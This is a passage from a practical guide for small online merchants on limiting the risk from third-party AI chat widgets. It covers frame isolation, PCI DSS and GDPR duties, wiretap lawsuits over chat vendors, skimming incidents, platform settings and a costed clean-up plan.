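Confining the widget to a frame also complicates sizing the chat box, because code inside a frame cannot resize the frame. In *Zoom Contact Center Web SDK*, Ben describes confining Zoom's chat widget this way on a Salesforce site. His code inside the frame detects when the chat opens or closes and sends the outer page the size it needs. This works, but it relies on names inside Zoom's code that Zoom could change without notice. The chat box might then be the wrong size, but the widget still could not access the customer's details.

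The shop can send selected facts to the assistant through the browser's cross-origin messaging. When a customer opens a product page, the shop's own code could run this line, where `chatFrame` is the frame above.

```
chatFrame.contentWindow.postMessage(
  { product: "LAMP-204" }, "https://lamp-chat.example");
```

The address at the end makes the browser deliver the message only if the frame still holds a page from that origin. The chat page checks that the message came from the shop and passes the product number to the assistant, which can look up the lamp in the shop's public catalogue. This works only if the widget has a way to accept the number, which the merchant should check in the vendor's documentation. If it doesn't, the assistant can ask the customer which lamp they mean.

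Messages from the chat frame to the shop's page need stricter handling, since an altered chat script could send anything. The page can accept a frame height within sensible limits and ignore everything else. It should never insert text from the frame as code.

Order questions are harder because the assistant must identify the customer. The shop's server could create a token that expires within minutes and covers only that customer's orders, and the page could pass it into the frame. An altered chat script could still copy the token, but only from customers who loaded the chat while logged in.

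### Card fields in the payment company's frame

The same-origin policy separates a payment company's frame from a chat script running in the shop's page. When a customer types a card number into the frame, the browser sends the keystrokes to the payment company's document. The chat script does not receive them and cannot read the fields afterwards. The frame sends the card details straight to the payment company, and the shop normally gets back only a reference to the payment.

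This is why the skimmer in the Optimizely attack could read card forms that shops had built themselves but not those in a payment company's frame. But the shop's page controls where the frame goes and what surrounds it, and a chat script in that page can change both. An altered script could replace the real form with a false one. The address bar would still show the shop's genuine address, so customers would have little reason to be suspicious.

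The payment company doesn't receive what a customer types into a false form, so the payment fails or the customer has to enter the card again. A merchant who sees a sudden fall in completed payments, or hears from customers who had to type their card details twice, should check the page for a false form.

If the merchant puts the payment fields and the chat in separate frames, each from its own origin, an altered chat script can't read the card number or change the page around the payment form. Any other third-party script on the checkout page, such as a tag manager, can still change that page.

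## What do payment-card and data-protection rules ask of the merchant?

Two sets of rules apply to a shop that takes cards and runs a chat assistant. PCI DSS, the card industry's standard, covers the scripts on pages where customers pay. Data-protection law, including the EU's GDPR and the very similar UK GDPR, covers customers' personal details wherever the shop and its suppliers handle them.

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council writes it, and merchants normally agree to follow it when they sign up with an acquirer, the bank or payment company that processes their card payments. Acquirers and card brands such as Visa decide what each merchant has to prove.

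### What the card rules require for scripts

Two requirements aimed at skimming took effect on 31 March 2025. One of them, Requirement 6.4.3 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), covers every script that runs in the customer's browser on a payment page, including any further scripts that a vendor's code loads. The merchant must have a way to confirm that each script is authorised and to assure its integrity. It must also keep a list of the scripts, with a written reason why each is necessary.

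The requirement leaves a lot to the merchant's judgement. Ticketmaster's reason for putting a chatbot on its payment page, that customers needed quick help there, would probably be acceptable as an entry in the list. A merchant who cannot approve a vendor's update in advance may approve it as soon as possible afterwards. A simple site can keep the list in a spreadsheet, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's guide to the two requirements, *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025).

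Merchants can also choose how to check a script's integrity, and the Council's examples include CSP and SRI. A merchant could therefore name a CSP as its integrity check and still run an altered chat script, a limit noted in the guide.

Under Requirement 11.6.1, the merchant needs a mechanism that alerts staff to unauthorised changes to the payment page's scripts or security headers, such as the CSP. The mechanism has to check the page as the customer's browser receives it, at least once a week or at another interval that the merchant justifies in a written risk analysis.

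A weekly check would probably have caught the Inbenta script, which stayed altered for months. The Optimizely attack lasted only 17.5 hours, so a weekly check run at a random time would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within it. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends frequent or real-time monitoring where feasible but does not require it.

### When a chat script falls under them

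On a conventional website, where the browser loads each page from scratch, the two requirements normally cover only the page with the card form or payment frame. If the lamp shop leaves the chat script off that page, neither applies to the script.

Many newer shops are single-page applications, in which the browser loads the site once and JavaScript then changes the contents as the customer moves around. A chat script loaded on a product page stays in memory when the customer reaches the payment form, even if the merchant hides the chat button at checkout. The Council therefore applies both requirements to every view that could affect the form.

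The location of the chat script also affects whether its vendor counts as a service provider under PCI DSS, which requires merchants to have contracts with service providers and check their compliance. A company that only supplies scripts unrelated to payment is not a service provider, as long as those scripts cannot affect the security of card data. A chat script on the page around a payment form can affect it, as one did at Ticketmaster, so its vendor probably does count. Moving the chat off the payment page could spare the merchant those contracts and checks.

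### What changed for shops that outsource card handling

Smaller merchants usually report compliance by filling in a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ). The shortest for online shops, SAQ A, is for merchants that, like many small shops, leave all card handling to compliant outside companies and store no card data electronically.

Two months before the two script requirements took effect, Malone (2025) announced in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* that the Council was removing both from SAQ A. Merchants and others in the industry had complained that the requirements were complicated. The Council also removed the related risk analysis. To use SAQ A, a merchant must now confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its e-commerce systems.

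Taken literally, no shop that loads a vendor's script could honestly confirm this. On 28 February 2025, according to Elliott, in *FAQ 1588 Just Landed*, the Council released a clarification. This answer, the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria*, limits the condition to merchants whose pages contain a payment company's embedded form. They can meet it in one of two ways:

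- The merchant, or another company on its behalf, protects the page with techniques such as those in 6.4.3 and 11.6.1.
- The payment company confirms that its form, installed according to its instructions, includes techniques that protect the merchant's page from script attacks.

Asking for a confirmation is much easier for a small shop, but it may not deal with the risk. In a guide published the next month, the Council warns that payment companies cannot fully address skimming on a site they do not fully control. A merchant with the confirmation on file can still have an unchecked chat script beside the payment frame.

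Malone stressed that the changes to SAQ A did not remove the underlying requirements from PCI DSS. An acquirer may therefore still ask a merchant about them.

### Three types of checkout

The lamp shop's duties depend mainly on where customers type their card numbers. The table covers a conventional site with the chat script on the page where the customer starts to pay. The acquirer makes the final decision on which questionnaire a merchant uses.

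| Checkout | Where the card number goes | Requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 | Usual questionnaire | Duty for the chat script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to a payment company | A page on the payment company's site | Do not apply, on the Council's clearest statements | SAQ A, without the script condition | None specific to scripts |
| Payment company's iframe | A frame inside the shop's page | Apply to the page around the frame, but are not in SAQ A | SAQ A, with the script condition | Protect the page, or get the payment company's confirmation |
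| The merchant's own card form | Fields in the shop's page | Apply in full | SAQ A-EP or SAQ D, which are longer | Approve it, justify it, check its integrity and watch for changes |

The Council's guide is inconsistent about redirects. Its scope section exempts merchants whose pages redirect the customer, but a table in the same guide makes the merchant responsible for scripts on the redirecting page. The clarification on SAQ A supports the exemption, so a merchant can reasonably rely on the exemption after checking with the acquirer.

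Redirecting keeps the card number out of the chat script's reach, but an altered script could still change the payment button so that it leads to a false payment page. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Do ASV scans in SAQ A apply to merchants with webpages* says that shops that redirect customers, like those with an embedded payment form, must have an approved company scan their sites for vulnerabilities. According to the Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors*, it added the scans because attackers were breaching SAQ A merchants "at alarming rates". These scans look for known flaws in the shop's own systems, so they are unlikely to detect a changed file on a chat vendor's server.

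When a shop uses an embedded payment frame, the payment company is responsible for the scripts inside the frame and the merchant for those around it. A chat widget beside the frame does not by itself rule out SAQ A. The PCI Security Standards Council (2016) said that content outside the frame is not part of the payment page if it is unrelated to capturing card data. That answer predates the script condition, which the merchant must now also meet.

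Merchants face the most demanding payment-card requirements when they use their own card form, whether the customer's browser sends the card number to the shop's server or straight to the payment company.

### What changed in 2026

Larger merchants often have an assessor examine them and write a full report. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allowed such a merchant and its assessor to agree to apply only the requirements in a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ). A large shop with an embedded payment form could have used SAQ A this way to leave out the script requirements.

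The PCI Security Standards Council changed its answer to FAQ 1331 on 4 August 2026. Its *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026) explains that the earlier wording could cause misunderstandings about who is responsible for what. The current text, *Can SAQ eligibility criteria be used as a guide for determining applicability*, says merchants should not use a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ) as a guide to which requirements apply unless the acquirer or card brand has agreed. A merchant that relied on the 2025 version should ask its acquirer again.

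The PCI Security Standards Council has also started to consider a new version of the standard. It collected comments on the current one, v4.0.1, from 3 June to 20 July 2026, and its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) asked whether any requirements need attention because of AI. A future version might therefore deal with assistants directly, but the script requirements of March 2025 still apply.

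### Controllers, processors and the vendor's contract

The GDPR puts duties on controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and on processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. The lamp shop is the controller because it decides whether to offer an assistant and what the assistant is for. The vendor that runs the chat is normally its processor.

The vendor usually passes the conversation to the company that runs the language model, which makes that company a sub-processor. Any company that hosts the vendor's searchable database is also a sub-processor if personal data reaches it. If the shop's own server calls the model, as with the WordPress plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested, the shop deals with the model provider directly. The plugin's developer may not be a processor, provided it never receives customers' data.

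Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the merchant, as controller, and the vendor, as processor. The vendor must agree to use the data only on the merchant's instructions, keep it secure and confidential, help the merchant answer customers' requests about their data, and delete or return it when the service ends. The vendor must also give the merchant the information needed to check that it meets these obligations.

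The vendor needs the merchant's permission to bring in a sub-processor. Most vendors ask for general permission in advance and must then announce each new sub-processor so that the merchant can object. The vendor must hold the sub-processor to the same data-protection duties, and it remains liable to the merchant if the sub-processor fails to meet them. A small shop that objects to a new model provider can probably only leave the vendor, but it at least learns where its customers' conversations are going.

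In practice, a small merchant accepts the vendor's standard terms with a click. The merchant must still choose a vendor that offers sufficient data-protection guarantees and take its own security measures. The ICO faulted Ticketmaster for failing to take adequate security measures.

### How quickly each company must report a breach

The GDPR requires a processor that discovers a breach to tell the controller without undue delay, but sets no limit in hours. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay.

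European regulators generally treat a controller (here, the merchant) as aware of a breach once its processor (the vendor) has reported it, so a vendor as slow as [24]7.ai was with Delta delays the whole notification process. A merchant can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report breaches within a fixed time, such as 24 or 48 hours.

If the merchant has convincing evidence of its own, for example from banks, it should not wait for the vendor before notifying the regulator. It can report what it knows and send the rest later.

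### When the vendor reuses conversations

If a vendor uses the lamp shop's chats to train a model for all its clients, it is using them for its own purpose. The GDPR treats the vendor as a controller for that use, so the vendor needs its own legal basis. The merchant also needs a legal basis for handing over the chats, and must tell customers that it does so. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but chats are difficult to anonymise reliably because customers put names, addresses and order numbers into ordinary sentences.

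The merchant can share responsibility for what a vendor's script collects. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. The case arose under the law that the GDPR replaced, but the reasoning also fits a chat script that gathers page context for the vendor's own benefit.

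#### The American wiretap suits

In the United States, customers have used wiretapping laws, above all California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, to challenge the reuse of conversations. Loring, Ramsden and Lee (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, write that the act allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more, without proof of harm. They also report that plaintiffs filed more chatbot cases in 2025 than in the previous several years combined.

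A shop is a party to its own chats, so it does not eavesdrop by reading them, but judges disagree about whether the vendor does. Some regard the vendor as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder the shop operates. Others ask whether the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own ends and, if so, treat it as an outsider listening in. The shop may then be liable for helping the vendor eavesdrop.

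Judges have ruled differently in lawsuits over website chats. In 2024, one allowed claims against the exercise-equipment company Peloton to proceed because the software provider was allegedly more than an extension of Peloton, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (2024). Later that year, another judge dismissed claims over the chat at Tonal, which sells home gyms, according to *Another California Court Rejects Privacy Claims Targeting Online Chat Feature*, a post by two Covington and Burling lawyers republished by Dissent (2025). The supermarket chain Kroger also won dismissal of customers' claims that its chat vendor let Meta mine their conversations, but according to the National Law Review, the decision was narrow and leaves other claims open.

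The AI case closest to an online shop's situation involves a Domino's customer who ordered by phone and later sued ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had taken the call. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), she alleged that it recorded her name, address and card details without her consent. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the judge relied partly on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described a system that learns from millions of live conversations a month.

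A lawsuit may be able to continue even if the vendor hasn't reused the data. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a Verizon customer sued over Google's AI for call centres. Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes only if its business clients gave permission. According to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*, the judge inferred from this that Google was plausibly able to use the data, which was enough for the case to continue.

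A federal judge in Illinois took a more lenient view in January 2026. Patients had sued the dental company Heartland and its phone provider, RingCentral, over AI that transcribed and analysed calls. The federal Wiretap Act has an exception for the ordinary course of business, and the judge considered improving the AI with call data incidental to the service. Inside Class Actions reports that Heartland was not liable for simply using the AI. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiff has since filed a new complaint, alleging that RingCentral trains its own models on patients' calls.

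The rulings do not yet show a clear trend towards either side. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) says courts are starting to favour companies, after a June ruling for the pizza chain Papa John's. Two months later, Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, reported that a judge had let similar claims proceed against the transcription service Otter.ai. Most accounts of these cases come from law firms that defend companies and so have a reason to stress the danger and their own successes.

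These rulings do not establish that any vendor misused a conversation, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the customer's allegations are true. They do show that customers' lawyers look for evidence in the vendor's terms and privacy policy, which a merchant can read before signing up. The merchant can also ask for a contract that forbids the vendor to use conversations for its own purposes. Such a clause helps under the GDPR and supports the argument that the vendor is only an extension of the shop. It may not end a case if the judge considers only what the vendor is able to do. *Ambriz* continued even though Google needed its clients' permission to use the conversations.

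### What the card rules leave out

Assistants mostly handle names, addresses and orders, which PCI DSS does not protect on their own. An altered chat script on the lamp shop's account page could copy addresses and passwords, but on a conventional site neither script requirement would apply. The two requirements also would not apply to a theft from the vendor's own servers, like the one at Gorgias.

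When a customer types a card number into the chat, the vendor's archive holds data that PCI DSS is meant to protect, although neither company planned for it. If a copy also reaches the shop's own systems, the shop may no longer qualify for SAQ A, which is only for merchants that keep no electronic card data.

The GDPR covers the account page, the vendor's archive and the access tokens that open customers' records. It applies to shops of any size, including shops outside the EU that sell to people in it. It requires security appropriate to the risk, but does not specifically require a content security policy (CSP), a list of scripts or a weekly check. A merchant may, like Ticketmaster, learn what was appropriate only when a regulator examines a breach.

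The merchants with the fewest staff to work out what the rules require also get the least specific instructions. A small shop with a redirect checkout can truthfully complete SAQ A, a PCI self-assessment questionnaire, without ever checking the chat script that runs on all its other pages.

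## What can a small merchant realistically do?

A merchant with no security staff can address much of the risk in about a day, mainly by changing where the chat script loads and what the assistant's app can access. Some merchants should check the shop's own software first, because attackers often infect shops without going through a vendor.

### Is the shop itself infected?

Since July 2025, attackers have put malicious code into 953 online shops, most of them running Magento, according to a Sansec count reported in *Hackers Infect 953 Online Stores With Scanner-Evading Code* (Mascellino, 2026). The attackers broke into the shops' own systems and hid a short loader among the banners and other page content that Magento keeps in its database. The loader made customers' browsers request instructions from the attackers' server, which sent nothing to security scanners. Sansec has not obtained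 the final code, so nobody knows how many of these shops lost card details, if any did.

On 30 March 2026, the attackers infected 471 shops in one hour through a flaw called PolyShell, according to Sansec's *Mass PolyShell attack wave hits 471 stores in one hour* (2026). By October, 169 infected Magento 2 shops still lacked at least one core update. Of these, 102 showed signs that attackers had uploaded files through PolyShell or another known flaw.

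Updating did not always keep the attackers out. They reinfected one fully updated shop on 23 October, an hour after it had passed a scan. They used an administrator account they had created, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Infect 953 Online Stores With Scanner-Evading JavaScript, Mostly on Magento* (2026). A merchant who finds an infection therefore needs to check for unfamiliar accounts and hidden ways back in, then change the shop's passwords and keys.

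Other attacks on shops' own software have reached hundreds or thousands of shops. *HexMage, Ten Weeks Later* (Helme, 2026) counted 533 shops that had the HexMage card skimmer in November. *Массовая эксплуатация 0day Magento и Adobe Commerce* (Antipov, 2026) reported in September that attackers had broken into more than 3,800 shops through a previously unknown flaw, which no merchant could have patched in advance. The three counts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

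These numbers are large compared with the 178 organisations in the Optimizely attack, but they are a small share of all shops. Sansec says it inspects more than 400,000 shops a day. If all 953 were among them, about one in 420 carried the loader at some point in 15 months.

Merchants who run Magento or WooCommerce on their own server have to install updates themselves or pay someone to do it, and this should come before any work on the chat widget. Shopify, BigCommerce and Wix update the shop software for their merchants, but hosted platforms can still be breached. Sansec describes a group that planted a skimmer in an analytics script belonging to the e-commerce platform Convertr.

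### What does each platform allow?

The table compares four common ways to run a small shop. WooCommerce is a free plugin that turns a WordPress site into a shop.

| | Shopify | BigCommerce | Wix | WooCommerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the chat only on chosen pages | Through the app's settings or the theme's code | Yes, by broad type of page | Yes, page by page | Through the chat plugin's settings or code |
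| Keep outside code away from checkout | Built in | The merchant decides | Design closed, but apps can add plugins | Depends on the payment plugin and the merchant |
| Set a CSP | Not on an ordinary shop | Yes, up to 1,000 characters | Enterprise plan only | Through a plugin or the server's settings |
| Limit or cancel an app's access | See permissions in the admin, uninstall to cancel | Approve at installation, uninstall to cancel | Approve new permissions, remove the app to cancel | Cancel its key, but plugins have no permission limits |

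**Shopify** protects the checkout most firmly. It runs code from merchants and apps in isolated environments, so none of it executes in the checkout page itself. The environment for tracking code cannot display buttons or forms, according to Shopify's *Pixels overview*, so an ordinary chat widget cannot work there. Product pages have no such isolation. A merchant who wants a Content Security Policy (CSP) on those pages has to put another service, such as Cloudflare, in front of the shop, according to Report URI's *Shopify* guide.

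Shopify also has separate permissions for reading the last 60 days of orders and for reading all orders, and it reviews apps that request the latter, according to its *App permissions and personal information*. An assistant that tracks parcels rarely needs an order from two years ago. The merchant can check what an app can access on the app's "About" page.

**BigCommerce** lists a shop's scripts in a tool called Script Manager. BigCommerce's *Using Script Manager* describes a "Storefront pages" setting that keeps a script off the checkout and order confirmation pages. Keeping it off the login and account pages takes some extra code. This matters more if customers can save cards, because they may then type card numbers into the account page.

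BigCommerce merchants can also add SRI fingerprints and write their own CSP. According to Report URI's *BigCommerce* guide, the CSP field has no documented report-only setting, so a mistake could break the shop for real customers. The field holds 1,000 characters, enough for four copies of the lamp shop's policy, but Intercom's list of hosts could use up much of that space.

BigCommerce can require a nonce on payment pages, and it automatically adds the nonce to anything in Script Manager, including a chat script. Eric Her acknowledges in *Script Authorization on Payment Pages* that the nonce does not check files from outside servers.

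**Wix** lets a merchant put custom code on every page or only on chosen ones. According to Wix, code set to run on every page also runs on pages the merchant creates later. Code can also load once per visit instead of once per page, so a chat script from a product page may still be running when the customer moves to another page. According to Wix's *Request* page, merchants without the enterprise plan cannot set their own security headers, so they cannot send a CSP as a header.

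An app's listing in a platform's store is weak evidence about the script the app loads today. In 2024, Wix's *Set Up an Embedded Script* advised app makers to load their code from an outside server so that they could change it without a new review each time. But if the vendor adds a permission after installation, such as access to more data, the app does not get it until the merchant approves, according to Wix's *Configure Permissions for Your App*.

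**WooCommerce** gives merchants the most control but also requires the most work. They can issue a read-only key to an outside service and cancel it in the settings, but a plugin installed on the site runs with the site's own access to the database. According to Report URI's *Platforms* page, WordPress has no official support for CSP. Merchants can add a CSP through a plugin or a server file, though a support worker for a security plugin warned that it can be hard to get right.

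A closed checkout does not protect the page before it. In December 2020, Sansec's *Threat Research & News* reported that a skimmer on about a dozen shops, including some on Shopify and BigCommerce, showed customers a fake payment page before the real checkout.

### What do small merchants do in practice?

The little direct evidence available, mostly from crawls and anecdotes, suggests that merchants often leave old software in place. Kaya and colleagues found many broken chatbots still on live sites. In the Shopify forum thread *[Deprecation] Script tags will stop running on March 1, 2027*, an app developer describes scripts left over from old installations whose owners never switched to the newer version.

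Clean-ups also seem to fail often. Of the 83 shops with the newest version of the Magento loader, 60 had carried an earlier version. Judging by HexMage, merchants do better when somebody tells them exactly what is wrong. The security company Confiant named 26 infected shops, and ten weeks later 25 of them appeared clean.

A small merchant is more likely to benefit from a setting that keeps working than from a weekly check that someone has to remember. This is a reason to remove scripts and permissions rather than monitor them.

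### Ranking the controls

The table ranks eight controls by how much they would have helped in five breaches and how much work they take. "Prevented" means the theft, as the attackers carried it out, would have failed, and "reduced" means part of it would still have worked. Each judgement assumes the merchant had applied the control to the vendor involved. The times are estimates.

| Control and estimated effort | Ticketmaster | [24]7.ai | Drift | Ribon | Optimizely |
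|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the script off checkout, login and account pages (15 minutes to 2 hours) | Prevented: customers typed cards and passwords there | Prevented: the malware read cards from the page where customers typed them | Unaffected: the data left from Salesforce's servers | Unaffected: the thief used a key | Reduced: no cards from checkout, but other pages still ran the code |
| Use a payment company's hosted checkout (nothing if already in place, otherwise a day or more) | Reduced: cards out of reach, passwords not | Reduced: cards out of reach, names and addresses perhaps not | Unaffected: the thief took business records | Reduced: added scripts could not read cards, but customer records still leaked | Reduced: cards out of reach, cookies and phones not |
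| Grant few permissions (1 hour) | Unaffected: no token involved | Unaffected: no token involved | Reduced: a narrower token reaches fewer records | Reduced: a key without page access could not add scripts | Unaffected: the script needed no token |
| Remove unused apps (2 hours) | Unaffected: the chatbot was in use | Unaffected: the chat was in use | Reduced: former users would have had no token to steal | Reduced: former users would have had no app installed | Reduced: former users would have had no script |
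| Load the widget only on request (3 hours) | Reduced: only customers who opened the chat | Reduced: only customers who opened the chat | Unaffected: no browser involved | Unaffected: the key worked without a widget | Unaffected: a page-testing tool has to load with the page |
| Send little data and delete it early (1 hour) | Unaffected: the script copied new entries | Unaffected: the malware copied new entries | Reduced: fewer passwords in old tickets | Unaffected: the thief read the platform's records | Unaffected: the code copied new entries |
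| Know how to switch the widget off (1 hour) | Reduced: the company had weeks of warnings | Unaffected: Delta heard months later | Unaffected: most of the theft came before the warning | Unaffected: BigCommerce removed the app | Unaffected: the public warning came after the clean-up |
| Use multi-factor login for vendor accounts (1 hour) | Unaffected: the attacker changed the vendor's file | Unaffected: the attacker entered the vendor's systems | Unaffected: tokens bypass the login | Unaffected: the key bypasses the login | Unaffected: the flaw was in the vendor's signup |

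No control in the table would have prevented the Drift or Ribon thefts for a merchant who was still using the app. A merchant can avoid that kind of loss only by never giving the vendor a key. An assistant that answers questions about products and returns does not need one.

Multi-factor login comes last because these five attackers did not need a merchant's password. Other cases are reason enough to spend an hour setting it up. Instagram accounts that used it were safe from the 2026 takeovers, and it might have protected the email-marketing account that someone got into at Nickey Kehoe.

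The off switch helps only if the merchant hears about an attack while it is happening. Helme published the Optimizely findings after almost all the snippets were clean, so a shop owner who read the post immediately could have done little to protect the cards. The merchant should still cancel any tokens after an attack ends.

#### Loading the chat on request

The shop can show its own chat button and load the vendor's script only when a customer clicks it. The address below is invented.

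```
<button id="open-chat">Chat with us</button>
<script>
document.getElementById("open-chat").onclick = function () {
  this.onclick = null;
  const s = document.createElement("script");
  s.src = "https://widget.chat.example/chat.js";
  document.head.append(s);
};
</script>
```

The vendor's code runs only for customers who click the button. Some widgets then show their own button, so the developer may need the vendor's command for opening the chat directly. The assistant also can't greet customers or offer help before they click.

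A cookie banner gives a weaker version of this protection with no new code. BigCommerce puts live chat in its "functional" category, which customers can refuse, and Wix's *About the Custom Embeds API* does the same. But BigCommerce treats scripts with no category as essential, and customers cannot refuse essential scripts, so the merchant has to set the category.

A plain link can work even better than a frame if the vendor offers the chat as a page on its own domain. The merchant can link to that page and remove the script from the shop entirely. The browser then keeps the chat and the shop apart, as it would with a framed chat, and nobody has to write or maintain a frame. The customer has to move to another tab, but that is a minor drawback for a shop with no developer.

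#### Removing an app completely

Uninstalling an app may leave its code behind. Shopify cuts off an app's access as soon as the merchant uninstalls it, so the app cannot remove its own code, according to Little Stream Software's *Tending your Shopify store to weed out old app code*. The software company Maropost tells its customers that its snippets stay in the theme for this reason. If a leftover snippet still fetches a file from the vendor, the shop remains exposed to whoever controls that vendor's domain.

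Shopify is phasing out script tags, an older way for apps to load code into a shop and one source of these leftovers. Apps have not been able to add new ones since 1 October 2026, and existing ones will stop running on storefronts on 1 March 2027, according to Shopify's *Script tag deprecation*. Some merchants will probably see an old chat box disappear that day. They should install the vendor's current version or do without the chat, since pasting the old script into the theme would bring the problem back.

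### The lamp shop's day of work

Suppose the lamp shop runs on BigCommerce and has an owner, two part-time staff and no developer. It gets 20,000 visits and 500 chats a month. Two years ago, the owner pasted the chat script into "All pages" and gave the assistant access to orders. In the table, the owner's time costs $40 an hour and a freelance developer's costs $100. These figures are assumptions, and all times and costs are estimates.

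| Step | Who | Estimated time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chat script to "Storefront pages" and mark it as functional | Owner | 15 minutes | $10 |
| Remove unused apps, leftover scripts and old keys | Owner | 2 hours | $80 |
| Turn on multi-factor login for the shop, email, domain and chat accounts | Owner | 1 hour | $40 |
| Keep chats for three months, and take old tickets out of the assistant's source documents | Owner | 1 hour | $40 |
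| Send the vendor questions and read the answers | Owner | 1 hour | $40 |
| Write down how to switch off the chat, and try it | Owner | 45 minutes | $30 |
| Load the chat on request and leave it off login and account pages | Developer | 3 hours | $300 |
| **Total** | | **9 hours** | **$540** |

The first step takes the least time and protects the most valuable data. The developer's work costs more than everything else together, but it would cut the number of visits on which an altered script could run from about 670 a day to about 17. This assumes that each chat comes from a separate visit, which means customers open the chat on 2.5% of visits.

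The owner leaves out a CSP for now. A developer might need eight hours to write and test it, then an hour each month to maintain it, which would cost about $2,000 in the first year. With the chat off the checkout page, a CSP would give the owner less for that money than the other steps would. A shop with its own card form should add one.

#### Is the assistant worth having?

Suppose the assistant fully answers 300 of the 500 monthly chats and saves four minutes of staff time on each. It then saves 20 hours a month, worth $800, and the subscription costs perhaps $100. If it answers only 50, it saves $133 a month, which leaves $33 after the subscription, and the shop would need more than a year to recover the $540 spent on precautions. The owner would then do better to remove the widget and publish an email address. This estimate excludes extra sales, which could change the conclusion, and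 the cost of wrong answers.

The owner can read a month of chat logs to get the real numbers, including how many customers asked about an order. If half of the 300 did, giving up order access would cost the shop up to $400 a month. A tracking link in every dispatch email could recover some of that without giving the vendor a key. It makes sense to send the links first, run the assistant without order access for a month, and connect it only if many customers still ask where their parcel is.

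### Questions for the vendor

The owner should ask in writing because a salesperson may not know the answers and a written reply is useful if the vendor later has a breach.

- **Can customers use the chat on a page of yours, with no script in our shop?** A yes allows the plain link.
- **What does your script read or send before anyone opens the chat?** The vendor should be able to list it.
- **Does your dashboard accept custom code, and where does that code run?** If it runs in the shop's page, ask for an alert whenever it changes.
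- **Which permissions can we refuse?** An assistant that only answers product questions should work without access to orders.
- **When a customer asks about an order, what checks that it is theirs?** The answer should be the vendor's server. Instructions to the language model are not enough.
- **Where do you keep our access tokens, and could one stolen key open every merchant's?** A vendor that will not discuss this at all is a poor choice for a shop that wants order lookup.
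- **How long do you and the model provider keep conversations, and does either of you train on them?** The reply should match the contract and the privacy policy.
- **How quickly will you tell us about a breach?** A fixed number of hours is better than "promptly".

A small shop cannot verify most of these answers, and good ones do not guarantee safety, as Delta's checks on [24]7.ai showed. The answers are most useful for ruling out a vendor or a feature before the shop depends on it.

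### First steps after a vendor reports a breach

The vendor's first notice may understate the problem. Salesloft's first notice, for example, wrongly assured some Drift customers that they were unaffected. The merchant should therefore disconnect everything first and work out later what was affected.

1. **Save a record.** Take screenshots of the app's permissions, the shop's scripts and the vendor's notice. This should take no more than five minutes.
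2. **Uninstall the app, then remove its script.** BigCommerce recommends this order because deleting the script first can cause unexpected behaviour. Open the shop in a private window and check that the browser no longer requests the vendor's file.
3. **Cancel any key that someone pasted into the vendor's settings.** Do this at the service that issued the key, such as the email or delivery company.
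4. **Ask the vendor what the intruder reached.** The merchant needs to know whether the intruder changed the script, read conversations or took tokens, and the first and last dates for each.
5. **Check the shop for changes.** Look for new administrator accounts, unfamiliar scripts, refunds nobody approved and altered bank details. BigCommerce keeps alerts about changes in Script Manager on the dashboard for 14 days and records them in the store's logs, but neither would show a change to the file on the vendor's server.
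6. **Call the payment company the same day if the script ran where customers enter cards.** Give it the dates and the pages.
7. **Note when the vendor's message arrived.** Under the GDPR, the merchant may have 72 hours from then to notify the regulator. If the thief has conversations, warn customers about callers who quote a real order.
8. **Ask the vendor to delete what it still holds, if the shop is leaving.** The platform cannot do this for the merchant. Shopify tells merchants to confirm deletion with the app's developer, and Wix's *Retrieving Data From Third Party Apps* also sends them to the developer for data.

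A merchant who wants the assistant back should wait until the vendor has explained how the intruder got in and what has changed since. The new connection should use a new token with no more permissions than the shop needs.
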